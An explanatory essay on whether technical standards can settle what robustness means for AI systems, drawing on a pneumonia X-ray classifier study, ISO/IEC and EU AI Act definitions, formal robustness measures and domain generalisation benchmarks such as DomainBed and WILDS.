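# Can industry standards settle what robustness means for AI systems?

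## What are robustness, domain generalisation and technical standards?

Robustness is broadly an AI system's ability to keep performing adequately when conditions change. Buyers write it into contracts and legislators into laws such as the EU AI Act, which requires it of the systems it classes as high-risk. But Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *A.I. Robustness* and found that researchers in different branches of AI interpret the word differently. Engineers who must show that a product is robust usually look to technical standards, published documents in which committees of experts set out agreed terms, tests and procedures.

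### One classifier, three hospitals

A company might build a program to spot pneumonia on one hospital's chest X-rays and then sell it to another hospital. The program is a classifier, which takes an image and returns a score for how likely the disease is. The company trains it by adjusting its internal numbers until its scores fit the diagnoses on a set of already diagnosed X-rays, the training data. It uses a smaller set of diagnosed X-rays, the validation or tuning data, to choose between versions. It then measures the finished program on test data, which are X-rays from the same hospital that were held back during development. Good results on the test data show that the program has done more than memorise its training images, but they are only limited evidence of how well it will work at the second hospital.

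Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested classifiers on patients from hospitals where they had not been trained. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They divided the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training (70%), tuning (10%) and test (20%) groups and used the Indiana images only for testing. Their main measure was the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients.

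Each hospital in this experiment is a domain, meaning a delimited kind of input or setting. A system's intended domain is the one its makers design it for and declare. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it receives in use. The shift from Mount Sinai to NIH was large. The average patient was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH, and the labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. Data that differ in this way from the training data, or fall outside the intended domain, are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives genre, dialect and grammaticality as examples of domains in text. Domain generalisation is good performance on domains that were absent from training. The performance drop, here 0.085, is the gap between the score in expected conditions and the score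 in changed ones.

Part of the problem was that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so a classifier trained on both hospitals could score well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from the two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. To test the effect of this shortcut, the researchers built artificial patient groups that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the classifier scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on those hospitals' images rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

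Testers can also change the conditions themselves, without data from a second hospital. A perturbation is a specified change to an input or to operating conditions, such as added noise, a typo or a new scanner. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the system err. Both are easier to produce than a new domain, but the tester has to think of the change first. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer. The hospital's archive had also stored those scanners' images with the colours inverted, a change nobody would have thought to test.

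Theory offers limited help, because the main mathematical accounts of machine learning assume that training data and later data come from the same distribution. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reports that no guarantees exist in the general case for out-of-distribution data. Performance on such data therefore has to be tested, and the results vary. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in three of their five comparisons. The other two, both in Indiana, showed no significant drop, but Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a real drop could have been missed. More recent results are just as mixed. In *NeuroPlast*, a classifier trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, mostly because it classified healthy lungs as diseased. In *Federated learning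 with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis*, a COVID-19 classifier lost only 2.5 percentage points on outside X-rays.

### What a technical standard is, and who writes it

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describes its standards as rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. They can cover products, test methods, codes of practice or how an organisation manages itself. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

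The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, with 18 standards published and 35 in development. JTC 21 writes standards mainly to support EU legislation and also considers SC 42's work for adoption in Europe. National bodies supply the delegates. Luxembourg's AI commission, for example, has 28 and gives local companies a way to take part in both committees. Engineering and safety organisations also publish standards under their own procedures, without national delegations. Two that matter for AI are IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics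 Engineers, and UL, which began as Underwriters Laboratories.

Each country in SC 42 has one vote. The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), set out the two organisations' shared rules for developing a standard. A proposal goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and enough of them, normally four or five, commit experts to the work. Those experts write a working draft. The committee then circulates a committee draft for at least eight weeks of comment and revises it until the chair judges that there is consensus.

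In standards-setting, consensus is defined as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to reconcile conflicting views. It does not require unanimity, and a party that keeps objecting has a right to be heard but no veto.

A formal vote follows. All national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The limit on negative votes can be the harder condition to meet. If only 30 participating countries vote, with 22 in favour and 8 against, the draft fails despite having more than two-thirds in favour. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight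 to publication, while one that needs them is revised and circulated again. The procedure establishes that enough countries accept a text, but it cannot settle the scientific question of whether a test in that text predicts how a system will behave at the next hospital.

Committees can also publish documents with less force than a full International Standard:

- A technical report informs. It may hold survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art, and it sets no requirements, so there is nothing in it for a product to conform to.
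- A technical specification covers work that is still developing, or on which the members cannot yet agree a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use and for feedback, and it may become a standard later.
- A publicly available specification meets an urgent need and lasts at most six years before ISO converts or withdraws it.

The difference matters for robustness because SC 42's series on neural networks, the type of program behind the X-ray classifier, includes both kinds of document. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report, and its introduction describes the characterisation of neural networks' robustness as an open area of research. ISO/IEC (2023) issued Part 2 as a full standard. ISO/IEC has circulated Part 3, on statistical methods, as an enquiry draft. A supplier who advertises that a product "follows ISO/IEC 24029" therefore tells the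 buyer little unless the supplier specifies which part.

### Four things a standard can fix

A standard can define terms, specify a test method, set a pass threshold or describe a management process. A single document may do several of these, but people can agree on one of them without agreeing on the others.

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), is a vocabulary standard that settles what AI terms mean. For instance, it defines test data as data for assessing a final model, and requires that they not overlap with the training data. Two hospitals that use the standard will at least mean the same thing by "test data".

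In a test method, a committee specifies which images the tester should collect, how many outside hospitals they should come from, which perturbations to apply, and what to calculate at the end. The result is a number, which is not enough on its own for the hospital to decide whether to buy the system.

That decision needs a threshold, a limit that someone fixes before the test. Traditional safety engineering has such limits. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, cites failure rates of around one in a hundred million per hour of operation for safety-critical systems, and adds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee them. The results from Zech and colleagues show how much depends on the choice. These are the scores of their three classifiers at home and in Indiana:

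| Training images from | AUC at home | AUC in Indiana | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.025 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.046 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 | 0.116 |

If a rule allows a drop of no more than 0.05, the NIH and Mount Sinai classifiers pass and the joint one fails. If it instead requires a score of at least 0.80 at the new hospital, only the joint classifier passes. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on so few cases, but the two rules would still conflict if the figures were exact, because the classifier that lost least was also the weakest of the three in Indiana. A buyer there would presumably want the joint classifier, which the rule about drops would have excluded.

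A management process sets rules for the organisation that makes or uses the system, such as who is responsible, what records they keep and when they test again. Two standards of this kind are ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, and EN 18286, the quality-management standard that JTC 21 has published for the AI Act. Such a process might well require the supplier to retest when a hospital replaces its scanners. It would not by itself set a minimum for the new result, so a company could follow the process faithfully and still sell a classifier that fails elsewhere.

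### What "cognitive AI" covers

An X-ray classifier is a simple case because it does one thing with one kind of input, and a doctor can in principle say whether the answer was right. Harder systems go by various names, including the loose label "cognitive AI". ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines "cognitive computing" as AI that lets people and machines "interact more naturally", which has little to do with reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead reserves "cognitive AI systems" for a proposed design that would remedy the limitations of today's models, and IN2P3's *Beyond Input-Output Reasoning* uses "cognitive AI" for machines that could comprehend and learn in ways current ones cannot.

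Engineers have a more usable account. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) describes a system that turns inputs into a model of its situation (perception), works out a plan (deliberation) and carries it out (execution). The system may also recognise the intentions of others, cooperate with them or learn new behaviour while running. Examples include driver assistance, automated vehicles and robots. The paper defines such systems by behaviour, so a neural network is neither necessary nor sufficient. It describes the core of a German standard then in preparation, and VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025) is a later part of the German rules for these systems. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, reads those rules as excluding software that finds cancer on a CT scan. They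 would presumably exclude the X-ray classifier too.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also focuses on what a system can accomplish rather than how. It lists ten cognitive faculties, including perception, attention and metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own processes. Drawing on both accounts, we can provisionally define cognitive AI as AI systems that perceive, reason and decide on open-ended tasks, including language models and the agents people build from them.

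The terms from the X-ray case are harder to apply to these systems. A general-purpose assistant has no obvious intended domain, since people use it for whatever they like. Its task may have many acceptable answers, or none that a tester can check, and then it is unclear which score should hold steady. An agent also changes its surroundings as it works, so a small perturbation at the start can lead it into an entirely different situation. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, observed that performance on a fixed task is a poor measure for systems that must handle situations their creators did not plan for, and asked what people "really mean" by robustness, flexibility and generality. Sifakis similarly complains that published guidelines set requirements for the cognitive properties of AI but often lack the methods to implement and validate them.

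A related, stronger claim is that robustness for cognitive AI has not been formulated at all, meaning that nobody has stated what must stay constant, under which changes and to what degree, precisely enough for two testers to reach the same verdict. If this is right, a standards committee could still approve a definition, a test, a limit and a management procedure. It is much less clear that these would amount to a formulation of robustness, or that a system that satisfied them would keep working in conditions the committee had not foreseen.

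## Is there an agreed definition of robustness?

Standards bodies, legislators and researchers mostly agree on the broad idea of robustness, but they disagree about which performance matters, under which circumstances, and how much loss is acceptable. The official texts mostly don't specify these details. Researchers specify them precisely, but in several different ways, so which of two systems counts as more robust can depend on the definition used.

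### What the official texts leave blank

The broadest definition is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the technical report that opens the 24029 series. It defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note in the report, it deals mainly with changes in the input data, such as a change of domain, but the definition also covers hardware failure. No useful system could meet this definition literally. Nobody expects a pneumonia classifier to keep its AUC on holiday photographs, for example. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, also point to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that there is always some data distribution on which a model's performance drops.

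The later parts of the series are more cautious. Part 2 refers to performance "under varying conditions". The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), repeats "any circumstances" but adds that the phrase covers "multiple related properties", which it sorts into two groups. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside the intended domain, and OOD robustness concerns conditions outside it. For a program that transcribes German as spoken in Germany, a cheap microphone is an in-domain problem and an Austrian speaker is an OOD one. This classification depends on the domain the maker declares. If the maker had declared simply "German", the same Austrian recording would be an in-domain problem for the same program.

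The draft also treats a change in proportions as a robustness concern. Suppose the program gets 10% of words wrong for men and 20% for women. With equal numbers of each, its error rate is 15%. The rate rises to 18% in a call centre where 80% of the callers are women and falls to 12% where 80% are men, though the program handles each caller as before. It is unclear whether the improvement to 12% counts as a failure to "maintain" performance.

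ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, places robustness under reliability. A robust system must maintain its level of functional correctness, which is roughly how well it does its intended tasks. The committee had to redefine functional correctness for AI because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", according to the standard as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*. The level to be maintained is therefore imperfect from the start, and someone has to measure it before judging whether the system has maintained it.

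The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) observes that the Act sets no parameters, metrics or thresholds for this, and that its drafters acknowledged the lack of benchmarks. In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses almost the same definition as ISO/IEC's technical report, with "a variety of" circumstances in place of "any".

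| Text | What must hold steady | Under which changes | Loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029, Part 1 | Level of performance | Any | Not stated |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Functional correctness | Unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid data; outside interference; environmental conditions | Not stated |
| EU AI Act | An "appropriate level" of robustness | Errors, faults, inconsistencies, unexpected situations | Not stated |
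| NIST framework | Level of performance | "A variety of circumstances" | Not stated |

The European edition of ISO/IEC's Part 1, approved in December 2023, is still a technical report and contains no requirements for suppliers to meet. Tamponi and colleagues nevertheless call Part 1 a harmonised standard, a status that would give suppliers who follow it a legal presumption of conformity.

The research literature does not define robustness consistently either. Tocchetti and colleagues analysed 560 papers and concluded that the concept is "ill-defined". They define it generally as the insensitivity of a model's performance to errors in its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but the two main branches of research they describe, adversarial and natural robustness, both concern changes to the input. Tamponi and colleagues found that in computer vision alone, researchers have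 used the word for accuracy on held-out test images, generalisation to new domains, and resistance to corrupted images and to attacks. In the papers that Tocchetti and colleagues surveyed, "performance" can also mean accuracy, precision, running time or robustness itself, and in the last case defining robustness as "maintaining performance" is circular.

### Three exact definitions

To compute a number for robustness, a researcher has to specify the details that a general definition leaves open. Let f be a classifier, x an input such as an X-ray, and y the correct answer. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the classifier's answer is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. The test set has n images with their correct answers, numbered from i = 1 to n.

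One definition looks for the worst small change to each image:

Ball loss = (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is a change to the image, made by adding a number to each pixel. ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, ε is the largest size the tester allows, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all the images. The "ball" is the set of all images within distance ε of the original. If the classifier gets any of them wrong, the original counts as an error. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) describes this as replacing the ordinary error with the maximum error over a predefined set of neighbouring perturbations.

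Much depends on who defines that set, and how. Tocchetti and colleagues describe three common ways to measure the size of a change. The L0 distance counts the altered pixels, the L2 distance is straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Take an image of a million pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Turning 25 white pixels black gives an L0 of 25, an L2 of 5 and an L∞ of 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice, gives an L0 of a million, an L2 of 10 and an L∞ of 0.01. A tester who allows an L2 of up to 6 includes the black pixels and excludes the brightening, while one who allows an L∞ of up to 0.05 does the reverse. Users may not know which perturbations matter to them, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) studies a relaxed form of adversarially robust learning partly to capture this ambivalence.

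A second definition averages over a list of ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and poor contrast:

Corruption loss = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(cⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The list has m corruptions, and cⱼ(xᵢ) is image i after corruption j. No adversary picks the worst corruption, so a classifier can make up for poor results on blur with good results on noise.

The third uses real data from several domains, such as hospitals, and keeps only the worst result:

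Domain loss = max over d of L_d(f)

L_d(f) is the classifier's average loss on images from domain d, one of the domains the tester has chosen. If each domain is a hospital, a few bad errors at one hospital may barely change its average. The measure then takes the highest of these averages, so good results in one hospital cannot make up for bad results in another.

The definitions can disagree about which of two classifiers is better. These error rates are invented:

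| Test | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Home hospital, unaltered images | 12% | 6% |
| Worst change in the ball | 35% | 60% |
| Noise | 20% | 10% |
| Blur | 25% | 12% |
| Poor contrast | 33% | 17% |
| Second hospital | 14% | 9% |
| Third hospital | 19% | 27% |

A has the lower ball loss, at 35% against 60% for B. The corruption loss is the average of the three corruption rows, and B does better on it, at 13% against 26%. The domain loss is the highest rate across the three hospitals, and A does better on it, at 19% against 27%. If the domain loss were the average across the hospitals instead, B would do better, at 14% against 15%. All of these calculations are correct. A clinic with an ageing, noisy scanner has reason to prefer B, and the third hospital has reason to prefer A, but a certificate with only the word "robust" on it would not help either of them choose.

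### Why zero failures is not an option

A committee cannot avoid these choices by requiring that nothing inside the ball ever change the answer. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows why this fails as a general requirement, using the example of a program that reads handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever the program reads an image as a 2, it must also read every realistic image within distance ε as a 2. Take one image that it reads as a 2 and another that it reads as a 3, and gradually turn the first into the second through realistic images, in steps shorter than ε. Because the program reads the first image as a 2, it must read each following image as a 2, including the last, which it reads as a 3. Only a program that reads every realistic image as a 2, or none of them, can meet the requirement.

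The argument assumes a chain of realistic images linking the two classes. If the classes lie far apart with nothing in between, a program can meet the requirement and still distinguish them. In medicine, cases in between, such as faint shadows and early disease, are presumably common. Hornischer also derives a more general impossibility, without assuming such a chain, from four principles that seem reasonable for robust and trustworthy behaviour.

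Letting ε be as small as each image requires removes the contradiction but leaves almost nothing to test. Typical neural networks are continuous functions, meaning that small enough changes to the input make only small changes to the output. A stop-sign detector that answers "yes" above a fixed score would therefore qualify as robust regardless of its training. Hornischer sees more promise in a probabilistic version. A tester samples images around the original, with closer ones more likely, and the detector must give the same answer with a probability above some limit, such as 0.7. He leaves open whether this version is satisfactory and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure distance between images.

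The ball loss avoids the contradiction because it counts failures rather than requiring that there be none. Someone must still decide how many failures to accept, which is one of the things the official texts leave unspecified.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues propose that any claim of robustness should specify which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what?") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what?").

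They illustrate the choice of performance measure with a video filter for children and a shoplifter detector. For the filter, precision is the share of the videos it lets through that are harmless, and recall is the share of all harmless videos that it lets through. If a change in the type of video halves the filter's recall but leaves its precision intact, children miss some good cartoons, and parents may reasonably still call the filter robust. But if new lighting in a shop halves the shoplifter detector's recall, the detector misses half the thieves it used to catch. Some researchers doubt the usual measures altogether. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that measuring robustness through task scores such as accuracy has no theoretical justification, and proposes a different metric.

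Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies to show how much the second question matters. Both studies used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, to detect disease, and compared the AUC before and after a change.

Two medical studies used "robust" to mean different things. In a study of kidney cancer, it meant resistant to deliberate manipulation. Researchers trained models on tissue slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested them on slides from Aachen. They ran six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each and recorded how often the attacks succeeded. In a study of tuberculosis, "robust" meant transferable to another population. Researchers trained models on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested them on held-out X-rays from Shenzhen and on American ones from the NIH, without any attack.

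Tamponi and colleagues conclude that even closely related uses need different tests, but the comparison supports only the slightly weaker claim that researchers ran different tests. The kidney study also moved from one source of slides to another, so the researchers could have tested robustness to that change, and chest X-rays can be tampered with too. Moreover, the "of what" changed along with the "to what", because the Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the labels on the American images marked features associated with it. A lower score there could reflect the change in what the labels mean as well as the change in patients.

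Freiesleben and Grote had already broken the concept into four parts, and Tamponi and colleagues build on their account. The target is the thing that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes that count, a wider use of the word than for a hospital or a dialect. The tolerance is how far the target may move. Freiesleben and Grote call a target robust if

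d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α, for every m in D

T is the target, such as the error rate, and M is the modifier, such as the hospital that supplies the images. The expression do(M) = m means setting the modifier to the value m, for instance by moving the classifier to the third hospital. D is the domain, d measures how far the target has moved from its starting value, and α is the tolerance.

Whether the invented classifiers count as robust depends on D and α. If D contains all three hospitals and α is 10 percentage points, A is robust because its error rate rises by at most 7 points, while B is not because its error rate rises by 21. If α is 5 points, both fail. If the tester then drops the third hospital from D, both pass, because at the second hospital A's error rate rises by only 2 points and B's by 3.

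The formula counts a useless classifier that gives every patient the same score as perfectly robust, because its AUC is 0.5 everywhere. Freiesleben and Grote deal with this by first requiring good performance in ordinary conditions, but that requirement is not part of the formula. Because d is a distance, a classifier that does much better at a new hospital fails in the same way as one that does much worse. The condition also covers every m in D, so an average over corruptions fits only if the tester makes the average itself the target. A committee could fix these problems by setting a minimum starting score and limiting only losses. It would still have to choose D and α, and Freiesleben and Grote hold that both depend on the use. They would set a tighter tolerance for a tool that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

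### Beyond skill at a fixed task

All of these definitions rely on a score on a given task. Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that such a score is a good measure when the task, exactly as specified, is all anyone wants done, but not for a domestic robot or a personal assistant.

Chollet uses "robustness" for handling new examples from a known distribution, and "flexibility" for handling a broad category of tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Adding tasks to a test of robustness does not make it measure flexibility. Developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare the system for each one, so a good score may reflect their foresight instead of the system's ability. He therefore wants tests whose tasks are new to both the system and its developers. He also wants test designers to state what a good result predicts.

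Chollet's definition of robustness conflicts with Freiesleben and Grote's. The pneumonia classifier that scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients has shown robustness in Chollet's sense. For Freiesleben and Grote, it has only met a precondition for robustness, because the data distribution has not changed. A buyer who asks for "robustness" probably wants something closer to what Chollet calls flexibility.

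The disagreement over words does not weaken his point about measurement, which also applies to the four-part account. A tester using that account checks the changes in D, and if that list is published, developers can prepare for them. Keeping the particular test cases secret helps, since developers must then prepare for a whole class of changes, but the test still misses changes that nobody thought to include in D.

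### Three readings of "not yet formulated"

The claim that nobody has formulated robustness could mean that no definition exists, that too many exist, or that people agree on the form of a definition but haven't specified its details.

A definition of robustness does exist, at least for narrow systems. Once a tester has fixed the test images, the distance and ε, the ball loss of a classifier has an exact value. Two testers estimating this same value might still report different figures, because the worst change is hard to find and a failed attack does not prove that no attack would succeed.

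The literature contains too many definitions of robustness, but this matters less than it seems to because most of them do not compete. A classifier's resistance to attack and its performance in Indiana are separate facts, so researchers who study one do not contradict those who study the other. Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for the variety: people want robustness for different purposes, the word covers unrelated phenomena, or it reduces to other concepts such as generalisation. They accept only the first, arguing that a single relation covers the cases. Their four parts easily fit both of Tamponi and colleagues' medical studies, which supports their view. Some uses do conflict, as Chollet's does with theirs, but these conflicts look like disputes over a label.

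The evidence favours the third reading, an agreed form with empty blanks, though it needs two corrections. First, "agreed" is too strong. Both Hornischer and Tamponi et al. build on the four-part account, and in its draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC would have suppliers specify a domain, perturbations and thresholds, which is close to the same list. These accounts converge, but no official definition in the table above contains the four parts.

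Researchers do fill in the blanks, but one study at a time. Zech and colleagues chose the AUC as their target and three hospital systems as their domain. They tested whether each drop was statistically significant but set no limit on how large a drop would be acceptable. A statistically significant drop can be small and harmless. Tamponi and colleagues' comparison of the kidney and tuberculosis studies likewise lists the perturbation and the metric but no threshold. Tolerance seems to be the blank that researchers leave empty most often. Data alone cannot fill it, because it depends on how much harm someone is prepared to accept.

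A critic could reply that a form with four blanks is not a definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* treats broad abilities as constructs, abstractions that no one can measure directly. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* says the same of robustness and describes every metric as an imperfect proxy for it. On that view, a tester who fills in all four blanks has measured something but must still show that it is robustness. On Freiesleben and Grote's account, the tester has nothing more to show, because the four entries fully specify what the word means in that case. The construct view fits better with what buyers want, since a hospital that was not on the tester's list still hopes to learn something from the result. The four-part account is easier to test against, and a certificate that gave the four entries would at least let that hospital see that it was not on the list.

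A concept can depend on context and still be sound. "Waterproof" also means little until someone specifies a depth and a time, which an industry standard does. A phone rated IP67 can withstand immersion in a metre of water for 30 minutes. A diver needs a higher rating, but that doesn't mean waterproofness still lacks a definition. If robustness were like this, a committee could settle its meaning by publishing a scale of ratings.

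Depth and time cover most of what matters about immersion in water, and both are easy to measure. By contrast, researchers have not agreed on how to measure how different two pictures are, let alone two hospitals. Nobody could have said in advance whether Indiana or the NIH would differ more from Mount Sinai for a pneumonia classifier, so Zech and colleagues had to run the classifier in both places. The "unexpected situations" in the AI Act are even harder to specify, because any situation a committee could list would already be expected. For language models and agents, even the target behavior is in doubt.

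## What can tests on unfamiliar domains show?

Testers measure how well a classifier works at an unfamiliar hospital by withholding one hospital's data during development and then scoring the classifier on it. Researchers in domain generalisation have run such tests on tens of thousands of networks. Their results show how to run the test fairly, and that passing it can mean little without further assumptions.

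### The problem in symbols

Suppose a company has diagnosed X-rays from k hospitals. Each hospital d has its own probability distribution P_d over pairs of an image x and a correct answer y, and the company's data from that hospital are a random sample from P_d. The company wants to sell its classifier to one more hospital, number k + 1, from which it has no data at all. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out the problem, the company needs a classifier f that does well there, which means one with a low risk:

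R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P_{k+1}

E stands for the expected value, so the risk is the average loss over all the patients the new hospital might send. The company cannot estimate this number and can only compute the average loss on the images it has. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the images from all k hospitals and minimises their average loss. This works well if the new hospital's images resemble the pooled ones. Specialised methods rely on other assumptions, for example that a feature which indicates pneumonia in the same way at all k hospitals will also do so at the next one.

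Theorists differ over whether to study error on the average domain or on the worst one. According to *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022), most use a 2011 formulation that treats domains as random draws, while some later work bounds the error under the most damaging shift.

### Holding out a hospital

With four hospitals, A to D, a leave-one-domain-out test has six steps:

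1. The tester puts all of hospital D's images aside.
2. The developer splits the images from A, B and C into a larger part for training and a smaller part for validation.
3. The developer trains many versions of the classifier with different settings, such as how fast it learns.
4. The developer picks one version by a rule that uses only data from A, B and C.
5. The tester scores that version on D.
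6. They repeat the procedure with A, B and C held out in turn, and report all four scores.

The simplest rule for step 4 is to pick the version with the highest accuracy on the pooled validation images. Alternatively, the developer can repeat the test on a smaller scale within the training data by training on A and B, scoring on C, and doing the same for the other two pairs. The developer then chooses the settings with the best average score and retrains on all three hospitals.

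The developer must not choose by the scores on D, partly because the highest of many scores is usually inflated by luck. If twenty versions would each be right for 80% of D's patients in the long run, chance alone gives each version's score on a sample of 400 X-rays a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will be about 83.7% on average, so a developer who reports it will overstate the version's accuracy by nearly four points on average. Scoring the chosen version on fresh images from D would remove this bias, but the choice would still have used diagnosed images from D, and a company selling to a new hospital has no diagnosed images from that hospital.

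Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much scores can depend on the data used to select a version of a model. In one of their data sets, the colour of handwritten digits is a misleading clue because its relation to the right answer changes from domain to domain. When they selected versions using data from the training domains, ordinary training scored 52.0% on the unseen domain, and a specialised method called invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8%. When they selected using data from the test domain, ordinary training scored 58.5% and the specialised method 70.2%. The specialised method looked far better only when selection used data from the test domain.

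Data from the test domain can also leak in before the developer starts work. Most developers begin with a network already trained on a large general collection, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the problem does not cover this earlier training. The difficulty has grown with the collections. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) that web-scale data sets cover so many domains that they may already contain the supposedly unseen one. If a model was trained on much of the web, keeping hospital D out of the final stage of training therefore does not ensure that the domain is unfamiliar to it.

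### Ordinary training is hard to beat

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of specialised methods, but they had tested them with different data, networks and selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed, to compare ordinary training with eight of these methods on seven image collections. They ran the full study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. When they selected networks using pooled validation images, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains and the best specialised method 67.2%. Under all three of their selection rules, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

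Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ordinary training even beat the best published results on several collections. On one collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with a published best of 84.5%. They suspect the improvement came from a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images.

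A successor, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), covers systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and concluded that specialised methods bring only marginal gains, but their results are more mixed. The best specialised method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6% in judging whether a speaker's sentiment was positive. The scores were 64.9% and 59.8% for recognising actions in an unfamiliar kitchen from video and sound, and 78.2% and 69.9% for diagnosing motor faults under unfamiliar operating conditions. However, the method that scored highest on the kitchen task scored lowest on the motor task, below ordinary training.

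DomainBed's result therefore needs some revision, because specialised methods sometimes help a good deal. But a developer with a new task has little basis for picking the right one. The problem seems no easier in medicine, where *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains only when the researchers had added an extremely strong misleading clue. A committee that required a particular training method would have weak evidence for its choice, so it would do better to require a result.

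### How much of a drop comes from the move?

DomainBed includes some artificial tasks, such as recognising cartoons after training on photographs, which few buyers need. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets with shifts that arise in practice. These are their results for ordinary training on four of them:

| Task | What changes | Score in expected conditions | Score in changed conditions |
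|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Spotting toxic comments | From all groups to the worst-served group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing computer code | Code repository | 75.4% | 67.9% |

These figures show that large drops happen but not how often, because Koh and colleagues included only data sets on which performance dropped substantially. They left out several others with real shifts, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations, because the shifts did little harm.

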